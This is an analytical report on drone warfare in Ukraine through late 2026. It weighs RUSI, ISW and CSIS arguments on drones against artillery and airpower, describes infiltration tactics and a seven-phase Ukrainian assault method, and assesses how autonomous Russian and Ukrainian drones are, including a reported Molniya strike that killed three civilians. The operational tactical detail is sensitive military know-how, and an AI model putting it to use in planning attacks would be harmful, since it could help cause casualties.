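Even 20 drones at several hundred dollars each cost far less than a tank. The main difficulty is time, because a defender who has to stop a column within minutes may not have 20 drones and enough free pilots within range. FPV drones also fly badly in poor weather, and most of their kills occur within 3 kilometres either side of the forward Ukrainian positions. These weaknesses matter much less when the front hardly moves, because pilots can try again the next day.

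### Bronk's case against substitution

Justin Bronk accepted in 2025 that drones had become the main cause of Russian losses. In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, he still advised NATO against buying them in place of artillery, armour and airpower.

Bronk writes that Russia has the most formidable anti-drone defences in the world. It has spread jammers and short-range air defences throughout its ground forces, fitted vehicles with nets and bar armour, and taught its infantry to shoot at drones. He adds that Ukrainian drones have been so lethal partly because minefields constrain Russian troops, while artillery, rockets and glide bombs force them to disperse. This is plausible because a vehicle stuck behind a minefield gives a pilot time for a second attempt, and scattered troops cannot all shelter behind the same jammers and guns. But Bronk doesn't estimate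 how much less lethal the drones would be without this help, and Ukraine now uses large bomber drones to lay some of the mines.

Bronk also argues that Ukraine's dependence on drones lets Russia concentrate on countering them. Shortages of soldiers, shells and equipment pushed Ukraine towards drones, and Russia responded with units such as the Rubikon centre. During spring and summer 2025, casualties among Ukrainian drone operators rose quickly as Russian forces located their hiding places and struck them with artillery, glide bombs and other drones. After fieldwork that August, Watling also concluded that Ukraine had simplified Russia's problem by narrowing its own range of weapons. Senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments told him that they used FPV drones very inefficiently because they had nothing else. This is the best supported of Bronk's points, though it is a reason to have several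 kinds of weapon rather than to favour any particular one.

The argument that Ukraine was slowly losing depends more than the others on when it was made. Ukraine had built more than two million FPV drones in 2024 and was a world leader in using them, yet Russian troops kept advancing. In the first two years of the war, by contrast, it had inflicted heavy defeats with massed artillery, anti-tank missiles and motivated infantry. To stop a breakthrough, many commanders still preferred anti-tank missiles or BONUS artillery rounds, which seek out armoured vehicles, because both act faster and more reliably than FPV drones. But Ukraine was also short of infantry and shells, so its retreat doesn't show that relying on drones was a mistake. An army with the same shortages and fewer drones would probably have lost more ground. Bronk himself credits drones with helping to prevent large Russian breakthroughs.

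Finally, Bronk thinks NATO has a better option in air superiority. Once aircraft can reach their targets, they can drop several guided bombs per flight, at $20,000 to $30,000 each, to destroy armoured vehicles, depots and command posts. Cheap drones would help by jamming radars and drawing fire from air defences. He cites Israel's air campaign against Iran as a recent example. The bomb's price excludes the cost of the aircraft, its crew and the campaign to suppress air defences, and Russia's defences are much harder to overcome than Iran's. His argument therefore depends on NATO being able to suppress them, which he says will take urgent investment.

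Kostiuk and colleagues agree that small drones do not replace airpower, and attribute the drones' dominance partly to both sides' weakness in the air. They also think NATO countries risk downplaying drones by dwelling on their inferior firepower, and could fall "hopelessly behind Russia" in training engineers and pilots.

### Why movement stalled

For its 2023 offensive, Ukraine trained to attack much as NATO armies do, by concentrating armour, infantry and artillery at one point, surprising the enemy and breaking through. Watling explains that this stopped working because drones and other sensors reveal the force while it gathers, so the defender can lay mines across its route before it sets out. Precise weapons then hit the most important parts of the force, such as mine-clearing vehicles, from a distance. If some of the force gets through, it uses up ammunition and fuel quickly, and the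 defender attacks the trucks bringing more, so the advance loses momentum before the attacker can exploit the breakthrough.

Drones have created a kill zone, a belt along the front where any movement is at high risk. In May 2026, ISW said it extended 15 to 25 kilometres from the front and that neither army could mass troops or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres. Tanks have largely withdrawn. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the whole front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. A Ukrainian tank commander interviewed in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) keeps his T-72 under netting and uses it as a fixed gun. The chief doctor of a hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that wounded soldiers now took more than three days on average to reach care because vehicles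 could not safely collect them.

Russia responded mainly with infiltration, in which groups of one to three soldiers, or two to five in Watling's 2025 account, walk through gaps between thinly held Ukrainian positions. They hold thermal sheeting away from their bodies to hide their heat, while a command post watches them by drone and directs them by radio. The survivors gather behind the Ukrainian line until there are enough to attack a strongpoint. Both sides' positions end up intermingled, with no continuous front between them.

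Infiltration works better when the defenders are short of supplies, and Rubikon's crews helped by hunting the trucks, ground drones and heavy bomber drones that supplied Ukrainian positions around Pokrovsk. The campaign for the city still took 22 months, and the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) judged that the advances would have been impossible without large commitments of manpower and traditional equipment. ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that Russian crews began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to cheap Molniya drones, which normally fly about 30 kilometres, in November and December 2025. In January 2026, it reports, they hit vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front.

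### An assault in seven phases

A few of Ukraine's better units had meanwhile found ways to attack. In October 2025, Watling described their approach in seven phases, which he pieced together from several officers' accounts and which are not official doctrine. The operation usually takes five to ten days, and the commander can halt it at any phase.

1. **Survey.** The attackers shoot down enemy reconnaissance drones and then use their own, with electronic intelligence, to find supply routes, guns, air defences, jammers and drone crews.
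2. **Isolate.** Drones destroy soft targets behind the sector, while laser-guided shells hit dug-in drone crews and other hardened positions. Bomber drones mine and crater the roads, and FPV drones attack anyone who still tries to use them. Some traffic can get through, provided that each rotation costs the enemy at least as much as it delivers.
3. **Degrade.** FPV and bomber drones strike command posts, ammunition stores and fighting positions inside the sector.
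4. **Fix.** FPV drones stay overhead, many without a target, so that the defenders dare not move and the attackers' map of their positions remains accurate.
5. **Suppress.** Ground drones with mounted weapons, rocket launchers and howitzers fire on the defenders while heavy jamming disrupts enemy drones. The jamming also disrupts Ukraine's own drones, which makes unguided artillery especially useful.
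6. **Close and destroy.** Armoured carriers bring up the infantry, who clear the trenches with grenades. Tanks fire on defenders who show themselves and draw fire away from the infantry.
7. **Consolidate.** Fresh infantry take over and dig new positions, because the enemy knows the old ones. The mines laid earlier now protect them from counterattack.

The first three phases take a day or two each, and the next three follow in rapid succession. Commanders try to launch the assault, preferably in bad weather, when the ground and the soldiers on it are at similar temperatures, which makes thermal cameras less effective. Drones perform worst in these conditions, which affect artillery least.

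This is better evidence of whether drones can replace older weapons than figures on the share of losses each weapon causes, because it shows what each weapon contributes. Soldiers rely mainly on drones until the assault begins, but they depend much more on guns and armour when they have to cross open ground under jamming.

There is less evidence that the method works. Ukrainian officers report losses of about 5 per cent in favourable terrain and 10 per cent in unfavourable terrain, compared with up to 50 per cent in assaults without it. Watling notes that the figures come from only two commanders, both of whom helped develop the tactics. The lower rates are for successful attacks and the 50 per cent figure is for unsuccessful ones, so the comparison exaggerates the method's effect. The method may also require a battalion's worth of support for one attacking company.

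### A new phase in 2026

By May 2026, ISW saw signs that Ukraine might be starting to break out of positional warfare, in which neither side can break through and the front moves slowly. Excluding areas that Russian troops had only infiltrated, Russia advanced an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of the year, down from 9.76 in the same months of 2025. In April it lost a net 116 square kilometres. Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in the Oleksandrivka direction in March, and two to five kilometres behind them near Borova in May.

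ISW cautioned that Russia had still taken more ground than Ukraine over the first five months of the year, and that neither army could yet move large formations deep into enemy territory. Re: Russia notes that ISW's territorial figures are usually the most favourable to Ukraine. The Black Bird Group estimated that Russia gained 82 square kilometres in May, while DeepState estimated 14. The trackers disagree about whether Russia was still advancing, but even the Black Bird Group's estimate is under 3 square kilometres a day.

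ISW's explanation begins with Ukraine's attacks on Russian air defences, which intensified in late 2025. ISW counted at least 107 strikes on launchers and radars from November onwards. These attacks let more drones fly further into Russian-held territory. Ukraine could then expand its middle strikes, which are attacks on supply routes, headquarters and air defences roughly 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front. In May its drones were hitting fuel tankers more than 100 kilometres behind the front near Mariupol and, by Russian accounts, vehicles over 160 kilometres behind it on the coastal highway to Crimea. One of the main weapons was the Hornet, a cheap American-made drone with a range of 150 kilometres.

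Nearer the front, Ukraine hunted Russian drone crews. The Unmanned Systems Forces reported hitting 117 launch positions in a single day in May. With fewer Russian drones in the air, Ukraine could briefly gain superiority over a small area. A Russian military blogger claimed that Ukraine did this in Dnipropetrovsk region in February by flying 300 to 400 drones at once over a sector 20 kilometres deep. Armour could then enter a kill zone that would have destroyed it a year earlier. Ukraine coordinated these steps through better planning, which ISW attributes partly to its new army corps and the Delta system.

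Some of the credit may belong to SpaceX, which blocked Russian forces' use of Starlink on 1 February. Russian commanders lost communications, and drone crews had to switch to antennas that were easier to spot and strike. ISW calls the cutoff a strong catalyst but not the main cause, because Ukraine had prepared its southern counterattacks for months and launched them by 29 January. Ukraine therefore did not plan the attacks around the cutoff, but it is unclear how far they would have got without it, since the 19-kilometre push came in March.

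### Bronk's argument after Ukraine's gains

These events weaken Bronk's argument that Ukraine's slow retreat counted against relying on drones in 2025. By the same reasoning, Russia's stalled offensive should count in their favour in 2026. Drones also destroyed air defences and cut supply routes far behind the front, which NATO would normally use aircraft to do. This is a larger role than the supporting one Bronk recommended. But Ukraine sent armour in behind the drones, so its gains don't show that an army can do without armour.

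Bronk's summer 2026 review of the air war, RUSI's *Four Years On*, suggests how he would defend the 2025 argument, though it does not return to it directly. He attributes the success of middle strikes largely to Ukraine's long-range raids, which forced Russia to spread its air defences across a vast country and left fewer systems and fighter patrols near the front. ISW puts more weight on the launchers and radars that Ukraine destroyed. Both explanations can be true, but if Bronk is right, the success would be harder to copy, because Russia's overstretch built up over a long campaign and NATO could not count on it at the start of a war.

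He also argues that larger, hardened targets behind the front need glide bombs or cruise missiles from aircraft, because the warheads on smaller drones cannot destroy them. Russian aircraft drop hundreds of heavy glide bombs a week on Ukrainian strongpoints and drone crews. In RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike* (August 2026), Sidharth Kaushal and Sam Cranny-Evans concluded that Russia will combine precision weapons with traditional artillery, because precision weapons alone cannot meet all its needs.

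### How long the advantage may last

Watling's RUSI assessment of 18 November 2026 was more favourable about Ukraine's position at the front than anything he had written a year earlier. He wrote that Russia's attacks on both ends of the fortress belt, the line of fortified cities in Donetsk region, were failing. Russia was losing more soldiers than it recruited, so its forces were on track to shrink for the first year since 2022. Ukraine was making small, successful counterattacks, and some of its formations were getting better at combined arms manoeuvre, which means advancing with infantry, armour, artillery and drones together.

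He expected larger gains only if Ukraine could build up reserves and coordinate its ground troops better with its drone forces. Russian troops were threatening the hills in the middle of the fortress belt, so Ukraine could no longer give up ground to gain time.

The middle strikes were vulnerable too. Ukraine steers many of these drones through Starshield, the government version of Starlink, and Watling warned that American interference with the terminals would make the strikes less efficient. Russia was adding interceptors and specialised jammers. It had also begun to replace its lost Starlink links with mesh networks, in which radios relay signals to one another, and was again hitting vehicles well behind the Ukrainian front. Brovdi warned that Russia is also developing its own, much inferior satellite service, Farrell reports in *Russia's expanding drone forces passes 100,000 personnel,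 copies Ukrainian example, Magyar says*.

ISW had said in May that Ukraine's advantage was temporary and that Russia would very likely find countermeasures. Six months later, Watling still thought Ukraine was much better coordinated and more skilled in middle strikes, but he said the two sides were in a race over air defence, networks and coordination that would decide which had the momentum in spring 2027. Funding for Ukraine beyond the winter was far from assured, and Russian strikes on its power supply were doing more damage than it could easily repair.

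## How autonomous are the drones, and how much does autonomy matter?

People still fly most of the drones in this war, and on the Ukrainian side they choose almost all the targets. Software has taken over parts of the job, especially the last stretch of a strike, where jammers often cut the pilot's signal. Russia has probably gone further with a few models that find and attack targets without an operator. Analysts disagree more about how much the software contributes than about what it can do.

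### What "autonomous" covers

Pettyjohn thought greater autonomy might still make drones revolutionary, and in 2024 distinguished swarms, which coordinate themselves, from stacks, in which every drone has its own pilot. The difference matters most for manpower. With two operators per drone, a stack of three drones needs six people, and ten such stacks need sixty.

Coordination is only one of six functions that people call autonomy, and a drone can have some of them without the rest. The oldest is navigation without satellites. A camera films the ground, and a computer compares the picture with stored images to work out the drone's position. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s. The Ukrainian report *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) puts the weight of the control unit in Russia's Kh-101 missile at about 20 kilograms. The newer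 Russian Susanin module needs only a computer the size of a credit card.

Target recognition software labels objects in a video, for example as tanks or trucks. Terminal guidance can work without identifying the object the pilot has marked. In target selection, software picks which object to attack, but it may still wait for a person to approve the attack. Specialists call this a human "in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless its supervisor intervenes. With a human "out of the loop", nobody takes part in the attack.

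The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous only if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Neither satellite-free navigation nor terminal guidance meets that standard. Ukraine's attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but it was not autonomous because people operated the machines remotely.

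The table shows how far each side had got with drone autonomy. It relies mainly on Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS, her *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), and Noah Sylvia's November 2026 article for RUSI.

| Function | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | In use on long-range drones by March 2025 | In use on Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones by late 2026 |
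| Recognising a target | In use by March 2025 | In use on the V2U drone in 2025 |
| Terminal guidance | In use by March 2025, on a small share of drones | Standard on the mass-produced Molniya by April 2026 |
| Choosing a target | Absent in March 2025, rare in November 2026 | Probably in use on the V2U in 2025; reported on a Molniya in July 2026 |
| Coordinating a swarm | Small trials in March 2025 | Inferred from V2U flights in 2025, unconfirmed |
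| Deciding to fire | People decide | People decide for most drones, but probably not for the V2U |

### What AI guidance adds to a strike

Bondar's 2025 study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about one for every 200 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year.

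Terminal guidance helps because it takes over before the jamming starts. A portable Russian jammer protects a vehicle out to 200 or 300 metres, while the software can lock on from about a kilometre away in combat. The pilot finds the target and flips a switch, after which one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone. Steering the drone onboard also avoids the delay in the radio link, which can reach two to three seconds. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module with these functions for $50 to $100.

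Interviewees told Bondar that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. These drone numbers are roughly what the strike rates imply. If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is one divided by that chance, which falls from between five and ten drones to between 1.25 and 1.4.

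Using eight or nine drones per hit means a hit rate of 11 to 12.5 per cent, which is near the bottom of the range, so the comparison slightly overstates the software's benefit. Bondar also says strikes with AI are three to four times more likely to succeed, but that holds only for crews who already hit 20 per cent of the time. For crews who hit 10 per cent of the time, the gain would be seven- or eightfold.

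Skilled pilots gain much less. CSIS gives them a success rate of 30 to 50 per cent without AI, which means two or three drones per hit, so the software saves them only one or two. It is valuable to an army short of experienced crews because it helps ordinary pilots most and they can learn to use it in a day or less.

The calculation starts only after someone has found a target worth attacking and a crew has flown the drone within sight of it. A "hit" means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may not destroy anything. If one hit in four destroys an armoured vehicle, it still takes about five drones to destroy each vehicle at a 75 per cent hit rate.

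The figures also don't account for an enemy who adapts. Nets and gunfire stop a drone whether a pilot or a computer is steering it, and decoys can fool recognition software until its developers retrain it. The hit rates come from interviews rather than a count of launches. Several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the software.

Bondar found that people still made engagement decisions and could override the software. But once a drone has locked on and lost its radio link, the pilot who chose the target can no longer call off the attack.

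### Russia's cheaper route

For the 2026 study, Bondar used Russian official documents and media, more than 150 Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Bondar found that Russia, like Ukraine, wanted drones that could still hit their targets under jamming, and was getting them by using simple software on very cheap aircraft.

The Molniya is a fixed-wing drone of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages, at a reported cost of about $300. After the operator marks a target, the software follows whatever stands out and moves, without identifying it. All the mass-produced versions have some function of this kind. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with 400 of the far more expensive Lancet. At that rate, Russia would use as many drones in under five months as Ukraine bought in its entire first order of AI drones.

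Manufacturers' claims were less reliable. Kronshtadt, a large Russian drone maker, had promoted swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it had fielded any. The Lancet's maker said it had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way to the target.

Russia's V2U is a more serious candidate for full autonomy. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, which an operator could have used to control them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, but carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software. Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone.

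The evidence for swarming is weaker. V2Us fly in groups of six or seven with distinctive wing markings, and Bondar suggests they may recognise one another by sight, but acknowledges that this is an inference. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. But drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

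### Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv

The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* reported in August that software had chosen the target. Investigators found a camera but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group sent radio signals to a base, according to *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026), Kun.uz's Uzbek summary of the report. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they also recovered a Jetson Orin computer with readable object-recognition code.

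This is strong physical evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but weaker evidence of what the software was looking for. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that operators directed the drone at first, so people still had some part in where it attacked. The many news stories about the strike go back to one investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts.

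By December, similar accounts were coming from Kyiv. According to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Zelensky on defence technology, said that jamming was forcing Russian drones to select targets with on-board systems. He said in a *Financial Times* report, summarised by the Ukrainian site Vlasti.net, that one program makes a jammed drone keep searching until its fuel runs out, while another makes it strike anywhere. If so, jamming may protect the intended target but endanger people elsewhere.

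Russia still uses pilots where it can keep a link open. Moroziuk (2026) reports in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that a jet-powered Geran-5 struck a business centre in Kyiv in September while a second drone circled nearly three kilometres up and relayed its radio signals. Software seems to be the fallback when that link fails. Beskrestnov is also the source for much of this, and for the claim, reported by the Russian outlet BFM.ru in September, that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks on drones. These reports reflect one well-placed expert's view more than several independent findings.

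According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones in 48 hours of daylight raids on Kyiv and concluded that Russia was using the city to calibrate its drones' guidance. That is possible, but a wish to terrorise the city would be enough to explain the raids.

Molfar and AIN argue that even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter to Russia, because the drones are cheap and plentiful. Such errors would still endanger people on the ground. Human approval is not a complete safeguard. The same study cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute research on operators who approve software's suggestions so quickly that they no longer judge them.

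### Sylvia's case for data before AI

Sylvia ranks integrated data and command systems above AI, based on observations and conversations in Ukraine. AI models need large amounts of good data for training and a steady supply once in use. Ukraine's data is scattered across its decentralised forces and suppliers, and reliable feeds are often hard to get even for routine battlefield awareness.

This is why most of the AI in use does narrow jobs, such as following an object in a video or helping a drone navigate without satellites. Ukrainian staffs are also trying software that suggests plans of action. It helps only staffs that have enough relevant data and officers who understand the model's limits, and Sylvia thinks such staffs are rare.

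Sky Sentinel, an anti-drone gun turret, can in theory find and engage Russian drones by itself, but crews rarely if ever use its autonomous mode. Technicians and users told Sylvia that the mode was immature and largely ineffective for lack of good training data, so remote operators control the turrets manually. Russia keeps changing its long-range drones, which makes retraining expensive.

The Delta system is the main example of what integration can do. It provides a shared picture of the battlefield, now also covers targeting and planning, and exchanges data with millions of users, systems and sensors. Most of it runs in large data centres outside Ukraine, while some urgent functions run on servers nearer the fighting. Soldiers typically reach it through a web browser.

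Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, depends on AI to identify sounds and on integration with Delta to get alerts to radar crews in time. Each station costs about $500. CSIS reports that the software can tell a drone from a car or a bird, and that the detection usually appears in Delta within 12 seconds. Because the alerts arrive in time, Ukraine can leave many radars off until there is something to look for, which makes the radars harder for Russia to find.

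### The Hornet as a counter-example

The Hornet, one of the main drones in Ukraine's middle-strike campaign, could show that AI matters more than Sylvia allows. But ISW's account of the drone's AI rests largely on Russian military bloggers. They hear what a drone has hit and may see its wreckage, but they can't easily tell whether software or a distant pilot chose the target. They may also prefer to blame Russian losses on clever software rather than on weak air defences.

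Watling's point about satellite links suggests that pilots still do much of the work, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian air defences would have helped any drone get through. The Hornet's results are good evidence that cheap, long-range drones are effective, but they do not show how much the AI contributed.

### Where Bondar and Sylvia disagree

Bondar and Sylvia mostly answer different questions. Bondar's hit rates describe what happens once a pilot has found a target, while Sylvia looks at what makes a whole force effective. If a unit has 20 drones a day and its scouts find five targets, it can expect three hits at a hit rate of 15 per cent. At 75 per cent, it has enough drones for 15 hits but still only five targets. At that point, finding more targets and passing on their locations quickly will help more than better guidance.

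Bondar and Sylvia disagree about data. Bondar wrote in 2025 that the war had provided plenty of data for training AI, and that a defence ministry team had built a labelled dataset large enough for accurate models. Sylvia found good data scarce in 2026. Part of the difference comes from the task. Years of drone video show many tanks, but when Russia introduces a new long-range drone, there is no footage of it yet.

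Sylvia also goes too far in calling these algorithms "useless" without integrated data and networks. The Molniya's terminal guidance follows contrast and movement and needs no network in flight. Choosing a target is much harder. The drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently found something to attack without any connection, but it killed three civilians at a petrol station, so the strike is poor evidence that such software can find military targets.
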